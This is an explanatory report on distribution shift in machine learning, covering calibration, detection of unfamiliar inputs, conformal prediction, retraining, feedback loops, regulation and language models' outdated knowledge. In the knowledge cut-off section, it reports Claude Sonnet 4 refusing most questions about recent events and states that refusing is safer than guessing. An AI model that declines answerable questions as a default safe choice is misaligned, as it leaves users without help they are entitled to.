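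Artificial distortions are a poor guide to natural shifts, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested the calibration of 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and new wildlife camera locations (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Ensembles again improved calibration. Networks adapted from large pretrained models such as CLIP were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of adapted networks were the best calibrated.

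Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used for temperature scaling. For single networks, this simple change worked about as well as methods designed for shift. It improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, but often worsened it on familiar data. The textures probably lower the network's confidence in general, which helps where confidence is too high but hurts where it was about right. With ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse.

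### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each case a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes:

- The highest class probability. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- The highest raw class score, before the conversion to probabilities. Scores of 10 and 6 give the same 98% probability as scores of 4 and 0, but the lower maximum shows that the input matched the learned features more weakly.
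- The distance from the network's internal features for this input to the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for how much familiar cases vary.

Dietterich argues that the highest raw score measures a lack of familiar features instead of the presence of new ones. An elephant with wings would still score high as an elephant, while an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree might be flagged as new. He reports AUCs from 0.73 to 0.91 for this score.

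Inputs far from the training data are much easier to detect than inputs close to it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard collection of tests, divides unfamiliar images into near and far groups, and every detector does worse on the near group, often by a large margin. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives results for a recent detector built on a model that relates images to text. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

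| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects from other classes (near) | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits (far) | 1.00 | under 0.1% |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images a day show new objects like those in NINCO. Despite its AUC of 0.84, the detector would flag only about 20 of them and miss 30. It would also flag about 48 of the 950 familiar images.

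Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are hard to detect because a classifier only needs features that separate the classes it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped heavily, and a distance score had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

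Larger networks learn more features, but the improvement is slow. To find the limit, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier's AUC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. *DUO* (2026), which scores images with a generative model instead of a classifier, reports an average AUC of 0.835 on near cases among small images, compared with 0.794 for the next-best method.

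Developers can also train the classifier itself to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of new classes in most of Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, but lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by over 10%. Using the unrelated images only for temperature scaling avoids this loss of accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same constant does not change which class scores highest.

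A low score sometimes comes from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced an AUC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, to a document test whose supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. When that class was left out of training, the AUC was 0.911.

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the whole approach of detecting shift through low confidence or unusual features is misguided, because neither is the same as coming from another distribution. They are right about detecting shift, but the objection matters less for abstention, since accepting an image of a cartoon cat does no harm if the classifier labels it correctly. Their objection is strongest for new classes, where every label the classifier can give is wrong.

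### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered a different approach in the 1990s. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, or a range of numbers, that contains the true one with a stated probability, called the coverage. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts the length of a patient's stay and wants 90% coverage:

1. It takes 99 past patients whom it did not use to train the model and records how far off each prediction was.
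2. It sorts the 99 errors and finds the 90th smallest, say three days.
3. For a new patient with a predicted stay of five days, it reports a range of two to eight days.

The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however inaccurate the model is, though a poor model produces wide ranges.

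Independent cases from one distribution are always exchangeable, but shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If the hospital starts to admit more complicated patients and a quarter of the errors exceed three days, coverage falls to 75%, and the drop can't be detected from the reported ranges.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to covariate shift with importance weights. Each old error counts in proportion to its weight. The new case also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error. The half-width of the prediction range is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total.

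In the two-group example, 80 old cases from A with a weight of 0.375 each and 20 from B with a weight of 3.5 each have a total weight of 100. If the new case has a weight of 3.5, the infinite error holds 3.5/103.5, or 3.4%, of the total weight. If the new case came from a third group and had a weight of 20, the infinite error would hold 20/120, or 17%. No finite range could then cover 90% of the weight, so the method would return every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

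Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% after a simulated covariate shift. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8%, but results varied more between trials because the weights reduced the effective sample size. The experiment used the true weights, which a hospital would have to estimate.

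The guarantee holds only under covariate shift, and only if every new input could also have occurred among the old cases (*KMM-CP*, 2026). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for label shift. Neither version protects against concept shift.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true answers arrive after each prediction, the system can adjust its ranges without identifying the kind of shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the update

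α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

where α is the miss rate the user wants, α(t) is the miss rate the method aims for at step t, err(t) is 1 if the range missed the true answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the first few steps might go like this:

| Step | α(t) | Coverage aimed for | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Covered | 0.105 |
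| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Missed | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Missed | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Every possible answer | Covered | −0.025 |

Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. When α(t) falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss. This keeps α(t) within narrow limits, and it can only stay there if about one range in ten misses over the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

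(larger of α(1) and 1 − α(1), plus γ) / (T × γ)

The proof makes no assumption about how the data change, so the guarantee covers concept shift. But it can be weak until many predictions have been made. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 lowers the bound to 1.9 points after 1,000 predictions, but makes the ranges swing more between too narrow and too wide.

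These are worst cases, and the method did better in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices, fitting the model to the previous 1,250 trading days. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well short of 90% coverage, while the adaptive ones stayed close to it. The paper's main results show four of the 12 shares tested, chosen because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight.

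*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it applies only to average coverage over the stream of cases. If coverage is 97.5% for a group that makes up 80% of the cases and 60% for everyone else, the average is 90%. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would also have 90% coverage.

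The update also needs the correct answer for each case. The music service would be adjusting its predictions using errors from 37 days earlier, and Hand's bank using errors from up to two years earlier. If people supply answers only for the doubtful cases, the errors on the rest remain unknown.

### Handing doubtful cases to people

Dietterich observes that people still do all the work of detecting and compensating for novelty. A plan to send them the doubtful cases has to specify how many they can review. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and flags every case from group B for staff who can review 250. While B makes up 20% of cases, the staff review 200, and the model makes 40 errors on the other 800.

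When B grows to 70%, the system flags 700 cases a day. The flags are as accurate as before, but the staff can't get to 450 of the cases. If those cases wait, the backlog grows by 450 a day. If the model answers them, it makes 105 errors a day, 90 on those cases and 15 on group A, even if the staff make none. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge during the San Francisco blackout.

Adaptive conformal inference can also cause a surge in cases sent for human review. After a run of outcomes outside its predicted ranges, it widens the ranges for all cases, including those the model handles well. If the system sends every case with a wide range to a person, it may send most of its cases at once. Developers therefore need to test abstention with many doubtful cases at the same time, and decide beforehand which cases can wait and when to suspend the service.

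A shift can also make a system confident in wrong answers, so that it sends too few of them to reviewers. In one of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA received a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even among answers with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

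## Retraining and data changed by the system itself

Retraining means fitting a model again on data that include recent labelled cases. Some of these labels can come from people who answer the doubtful cases that the model passes to them. Retraining is the most general remedy for distribution shift, because new labels can reflect any kind of change, including concept shift. But it is expensive, because the developer has to collect and clean the data, run the training and check the result. Each new version may also bring new faults.

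### On a schedule or on an alarm

A company that retrains every January can plan the work and have the labels ready. But if conditions change suddenly at a random point in the year, it keeps using the outdated model for six months on average, and in a year with little change it pays for an update it did not need. Retraining when an alarm detects a change can avoid both problems, but alarms can be false, late, or so early that there is not enough new data to retrain on. For example, ADWIN could detect a fall like Instacart's from about 60 new predictions, far too few to retrain a model that covers thousands of products.

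*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) frames the decision as a choice between two costs. Keeping an old model has a staleness cost, such as the extra mistakes it makes, and replacing it has a retraining cost in the same units. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over the whole time a system is in use:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

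Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.9 and each period is a month, one retraining costs as much as getting 90% of a month's predictions wrong.

Suppose that one more month of fresh data never changes a retrained model's error rate by more than half a point. Retraining halfway through the year then lowers the error rate by at most 3 points in each of the six remaining months, or 18 points in total. This is far less than 90, so the company should keep the old model. Regol and colleagues prove a general limit on the best number of retrainings over T periods:

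number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

where L is the largest change in error rate from one more period of fresh data. For the example this is 12 − √(0.9 / 0.005), which is below zero.

Regol and colleagues compared several retraining policies on seven data sets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, over a range of retraining costs. At the 5% significance level, retraining when ADWIN raised an alarm cost less than retraining on a fixed schedule on six of the seven data sets. Retraining on two other alarms cost more than the schedule on five. The choice between a schedule and an alarm therefore depends on which alarm the developer uses.

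Regol and colleagues' own method did better than both kinds of policy. It forecasts the error rates of the old model and of possible new ones, and retrains when the expected saving justifies the cost. It had the lowest total cost on every data set except flight delays, where an earlier method did slightly better. Its main advantage is that it accounts for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, the best policy in hindsight was to retrain between five and six times when that cost was low (α = 0.1) and never when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN triggered one retraining on average in both cases.

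### How much old data to keep

Whatever prompts the update, the developer has to decide how far back the training data should go. Including older cases reduces chance error but makes the data less current. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and, for simplicity, learns their outcomes at once. It wants to estimate the current default rate, which is about 20% and rising by 0.2 percentage points a month.

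| Loans used | Typical chance error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months | 2.3 points | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Last 9 months | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Last 36 months | 0.7 points | 3.7 points | 3.8 points |

Nine months is about the best choice here. A lender with 10,000 loans a month would do best with only two months, because it has little random error to reduce.

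Medical studies also find that old data become less useful, but often slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews one study in which models trained on older patient records did worse than models trained on recent ones. In another, based on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, models that predict deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year. In a third, models of acute kidney injury ranked patients about equally well for nine years, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Such a model may need only recalibration, which corrects the probabilities without changing the ranking and is much less work than retraining.

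### Losing earlier skills

A developer can save time by training an existing neural network further on new cases alone. But the network uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, so this training can change parameters that the old tasks depend on. The resulting loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that it harms future patients who resemble the older cases, such as people with a rare disease.

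An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it much less accurate for a small group. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 1 percentage point for 98% of patients and lowers it by 40 points for the 2% with a rare disease. Overall accuracy still rises by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.18 points.

The usual remedies are to mix old cases into the new training data, penalise large changes to the parameters, or freeze some parameters. All three can preserve knowledge that has become false. If a hospital retrained a sepsis model in April 2020 on data that included fever patients from 2018, the model would partly relearn what a fever indicated in 2018. Someone has to judge which old cases still have the right answer, as MYCIN's maintainers would have had to do with their library of past cases.

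### Reliability as a control problem

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, treat the maintenance of a model as a control problem, in which a controller observes the state of a system and chooses an action at each step. The state is the model's AUC and expected calibration error on one year's loans. The controller can do nothing, recalibrate at a cost of 1, retrain at a cost of 5, or do both at a cost of 6. The aim is to keep both the total cost and the volatility low, where

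volatility = average yearly value of |change in AUC| + |change in calibration error|

They used 1.35 million American loans, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained the first model on loans issued before 2010 and then went through the years 2010 to 2018 in order. Each year, the controller measures how much the inputs have changed:

- After a small change, it does nothing.
- After a moderate change, it recalibrates if the calibration error has reached an alarm level.
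- After a large change, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either measure has reached its alarm level.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Controller | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

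The controller retrained once and recalibrated twice. This should cost 7, so the reported cost of 12 probably includes 5 for training the first model. Even at 12, the controller achieved about three-fifths of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

The claim that the controller also made performance steadier is much weaker. The 95% interval for its volatility (0.026 to 0.069) is almost the same as the interval for yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066). Rahman and Tabassum also derived the thresholds from the same nine years on which they tested the policies. They compared 23 distinct versions of the controller and chose the one with the lowest volatility among those with a cost of at most 15. A lender in 2010 could not have made that choice. The experiment also assumes that the lender has every loan's outcome by the end of the year, which would not have been possible.

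Low volatility is also a questionable goal, since a model can perform equally badly every year. Rahman and Tabassum chose a version of the controller with a mean calibration error of 3.2 points because it was less volatile than a version with one fewer recalibration and an error of 2.6 points. Their rule also does nothing when the inputs are stable, even if the AUC has collapsed, so it would not respond to a pure concept shift.

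### When treated patients look like false alarms

All these policies assume that recent cases show how well a model is working, but that may not be true once people act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall to the dangerous level the model predicted.

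Suppose that the model correctly predicts a 60% risk of low blood pressure for 100 patients, and that treatment halves this risk. If doctors treat all 100, only 30 will have low blood pressure. The other 70 will look like false alarms, although treatment protected 30 of them. Recalibrating the model on these results would lower the predicted risk to 30%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, they will leave the next 100 such patients untreated, and 60 will have low blood pressure. Another update would raise the predicted risk to 60% again, and the cycle would repeat.

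In this example, the better the treatment works, the worse the model appears to perform. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves a related result: a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because its use has changed nothing. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign of either success or ordinary drift, and it may be impossible to tell which from the records alone.

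A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They do not receive ECMO and they die, so the retrained model estimates their chance at 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not show it, because none of them receive it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes the same problem with tests that predict a poor outcome for patients with brain injuries. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have recovered, the mistaken prediction is recorded as correct.

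Balcarcel and colleagues suggest using the model in some hospital units, chosen at random, and not in others. In the blood-pressure example, there would be about 60 events per 100 high-risk patients in units without the model and about 30 in units with it. That difference would show that the predictions were right and the treatment worked. But such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. Another option is to predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment. Without a randomised trial, this requires data on every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

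### Lenders and the people they reject

Rahman and Tabassum's data include only loans that a lender granted, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem and notes that one common response is to train and test on the accepted applicants as if they were the whole population.

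A model trained only on cases that earlier decisions selected can be wrong even with plenty of data. Suppose 30% of self-employed applicants would default on a loan. Loan officers accept only those with excellent references, 5% of whom default, but the database does not record the references. A model trained on the accepted applicants estimates that self-employed people have a 5% risk of default. If the lender then replaces the officers with the model and accepts all self-employed applicants, 30% will default.

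Retraining would correct a lending model that underestimates a group's risk, because the resulting defaults would appear in the new data. But if the model wrongly rates a group as high-risk, the lender rejects everyone in it, and the mistake can last indefinitely because no later data show that they would have repaid.

Reject inference estimates the missing labels of rejected applicants. The method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) labels only those with the highest and lowest predicted risks, which it can label with the most confidence, and adds more bad risks than good ones to the training data. It uses one kind of model to label them and another to score new applicants, so that the second is less likely to amplify the first one's bias. The estimated labels still come from a model trained on accepted applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) recommends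 testing such methods on an unbiased sample with the real outcomes of both accepted and rejected applicants.

A lender can get such outcomes by accepting a random few of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it would normally reject 1,000 a month and accepts 20 of them, a default rate of 30% would mean six more defaults a month. In return, it would find out whether its reasons for rejecting people are still valid.

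### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using that model. The model's performative risk is R(f_θ, D(θ)). Changing θ affects this risk twice, by changing the predictions and by changing the data. This leads to two different goals:

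- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that it produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number θ, and the average outcome then becomes 10 + 0.5θ. With squared error, retraining sets θ to the latest average. Starting from zero, θ becomes 10, 15, 17.5 and then 18.75. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, where θ would stop changing because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

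Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The limit on the response depends on the loss, which must vary smoothly with the data and curve upwards clearly on both sides of its minimum. Under these conditions, each retraining changes the model less than the one before. In the example, each change is half as large as the last. If the average outcome were 10 + 1.2θ, each change would be 1.2 times as large as the last, and the predictions would grow without limit, from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and so on. Under the doctors' 50% treatment rule, no stable prediction exists, and retraining makes the prediction alternate between 60% and 30%.

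Smaller updates can help retraining settle on a stable prediction. Suppose an app predicts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the actual delay becomes 22 − 1.2θ. The stable prediction is 10 minutes, because it produces a delay of 10 minutes. Starting from 9, full retraining gives 11.2, 8.6 and 11.7, moving further from 10 each time. If the developer moves the prediction only halfway to the latest delay, the sequence is 10.1, 9.99 and 10.0. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more general version, which adds a penalty to retraining to prevent large jumps.

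### A stable model may not be the best one

In the example that converges to 20, the stable prediction is also optimal, as long as the spread of outcomes around their average does not change. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, in which the stable and optimal predictions differ. It has two equally large groups of people. With numbers filled in, the model gives the first group a probability of 0.5 + θ, and their actual probability becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ. The model gives the second group a probability of 0.5 − θ, and their actual probability becomes 0.3 − 0.2θ.

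| Model | θ | Prediction for first group | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's probabilities are exaggerated. The exaggeration makes them less accurate, but it also makes the outcomes more predictable, and the second effect is larger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, in their review of the field, *Performative Prediction*. "Optimal" means only that the model has the lowest loss for whoever runs it. For example, a bank could reduce its prediction errors by charging doubtful customers so much that almost all of them default.

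*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the worst model. Suppose a shop gives a product θ metres of shelf, up to a maximum of 10, and earns zθ − ½θ², where z is customers' interest. For any given z, the best length is z metres. But interest depends on how prominent the product is, and settles at 0.6θ. Starting from 10 metres and matching the shelf to current interest each time, the shop cuts it to 6, then 3.6, then 2.2, and eventually almost to nothing, when it earns almost nothing. If it had kept all 10 metres, it would have earned 6 × 10 − ½ × 10² = 10.

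At each step, the shop's data supported the cut. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Current data can show that a model is stable, but not how customers would behave under a different one. To find out, the shop would have to try a longer shelf.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. Their experiment used real credit records, but a formula determined how applicants changed their behaviour, so it does not show how strongly real populations respond.

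### Rules written for fixed products

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that rules for medical technology have traditionally been written for products that stay the same after approval. If every retraining needed a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which are covered by its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk,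 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other changes still require a new application.

This kind of plan suits a model that is retrained yearly, with a fixed test for each new version. But if the test counts successfully treated patients as false alarms, the manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and release a worse model. The test therefore has to account for treatment.

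The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in lending and medicine. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and deal with any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after it goes on the market. Article 43 resembles the American approach in that it requires no new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that formed part of the original assessment.

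These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that assess people's credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing associations.

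## Language models and agents in changing environments

A lender can retrain its model in an afternoon, but retraining a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a major project. Developers release new versions months apart, and the world changes between releases.

It is hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a model that has learned from much of the web. Almost every long question is new word for word, so the lack of an exact match means little. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether something similar was in it, and CLIP's results showed how easily a supposedly shifted test can overlap with web data. It is more useful to ask in what way an input is new:

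- A fact may have changed. PayPal got a new chief executive in March 2026, so the old answer to a familiar question became wrong, which is concept shift.
- Familiar parts may come in a new combination, such as two known operations in an order the model has never seen.
- The whole task may be new, such as a game whose rules and goal nobody has explained.
- A tool or interface may have changed. If a button that used to need one click now needs two, the same action has a different result, which is concept shift again.

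### Facts after the cut-off

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date when its training data end. To measure it, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, each with an answer that nobody could have known in advance. It used another model to score each response from 0 to 2, and then used a statistical method to look for dates when the average score dropped.

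| Model | Period of the events | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Up to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Up to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | After September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% |

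Anthropic's stated cut-off for Claude Sonnet 4 was January 2025, which matches the second drop, but the model's knowledge had become patchier almost two years earlier. The drop for gpt-oss-120b came ten months before its stated cut-off. Refusals complicate these measurements, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events will score badly even on events in its training data. But refusing is safer than guessing. For events after its drop, gpt-oss-120b still answered about two-thirds of the questions, mostly wrongly.

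Errors can also increase gradually. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines from different years and found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off. The paper suggests that new guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have had time to cite them. Models may therefore be almost as inaccurate on guidelines published shortly before the cut-off as on those published after it.

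Users may not notice that an answer is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers required action. The level equaled a limit the European Union had set in February 2024, but the model's answer was based on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no uncertainty.

Newer models contain more knowledge, but their performance does not necessarily decline more slowly over time. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the performance of newer models often declined faster on material from after their release. This may be partly because a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points.

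A different problem arises when the provider changes the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered a set of radiology examination questions and, several months later, chose a different answer to 25.5% of them. The questions and correct answers had not changed, so this was not distribution shift. Some of the differences may have been due to chance, because language models can answer the same question differently on the same day.

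### What search repairs

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, which resembles adding the month to a shop's sales model. If the input includes the current page about PayPal, the correct answer depends on that page, and the model can rely on its general ability to read.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested language models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cut-off reported by any of the models' developers. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about these facts correctly. With its own search tool, it got 93.5% right, not counting questions it declined. Six other model configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4% when they could search a fixed set of results that always included the right page.

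Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model read only the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026, the team asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. Across all models in the controlled tests, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

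Models may open fewer pages for certain kinds of question, so this comparison doesn't prove that reading the page prevents errors. In a more convincing experiment, on claims about which club a footballer plays for, one model accepted the outdated claim 14 times out of 50 when it had to find the page itself, and never when it was given the page. A smaller model still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page, down from 16. Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly the models' inner layers favoured each club, and found that in some of these failures the new club led at first but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

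Search helps less when a question requires several steps or the sources disagree. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such questions. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it, while the weakest scored 11.8% and 16.0%. These scores are low partly because question writers revised the hardest questions until leading models consistently failed.

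To find the cause of each error, Hu and colleagues reran the model with only the documents that contained the answer. If it answered correctly, they added the other search results back. For the two best models, the most common cause of error was misleading information in these other results. For example, an old page about who has won the most Album of the Year awards may report a tie that has since been broken. A newer page may name the leader among performing artists only, so choosing the latest page would give the wrong answer.

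Some of the test's reference answers had also gone out of date. Hu and colleagues checked them and found that 76% of the annotation errors arose because the correct answer had changed after it was recorded.

### Does step-by-step reasoning carry over?

A language model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues claimed in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025) that this works only on problems close to the training data.

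They could not test the claim directly on commercial models, whose training data is unknown, so they trained small models from scratch on an artificial task. The task used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

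| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate steps right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |

The models made no errors on familiar combinations. In the first row, they apparently made the first move correctly and then replaced the letters, as in a combination they knew. In the second, they used the familiar order and got the right answer because the order makes no difference. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

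Zhao and colleagues back their claim with a theorem:

test risk ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the risk. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is then compatible with any result from perfect success to complete failure, so the argument depends on the experiments.

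These models were tiny and trained on very little data, so the results might not apply to larger ones. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by training models with up to 3 billion parameters and adapting two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion, to the same task. They found a similar pattern. But the larger models also learned the task from a few combinations, so their training did little to encourage treating the two operations as separate tools that could be combined freely. The experiments are therefore good evidence that size does not make up for narrow training data, but weaker evidence about models trained on many kinds of problem.

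The failure was also easy to repair. Models quickly learned a new combination when about 15 in every 100,000 training examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

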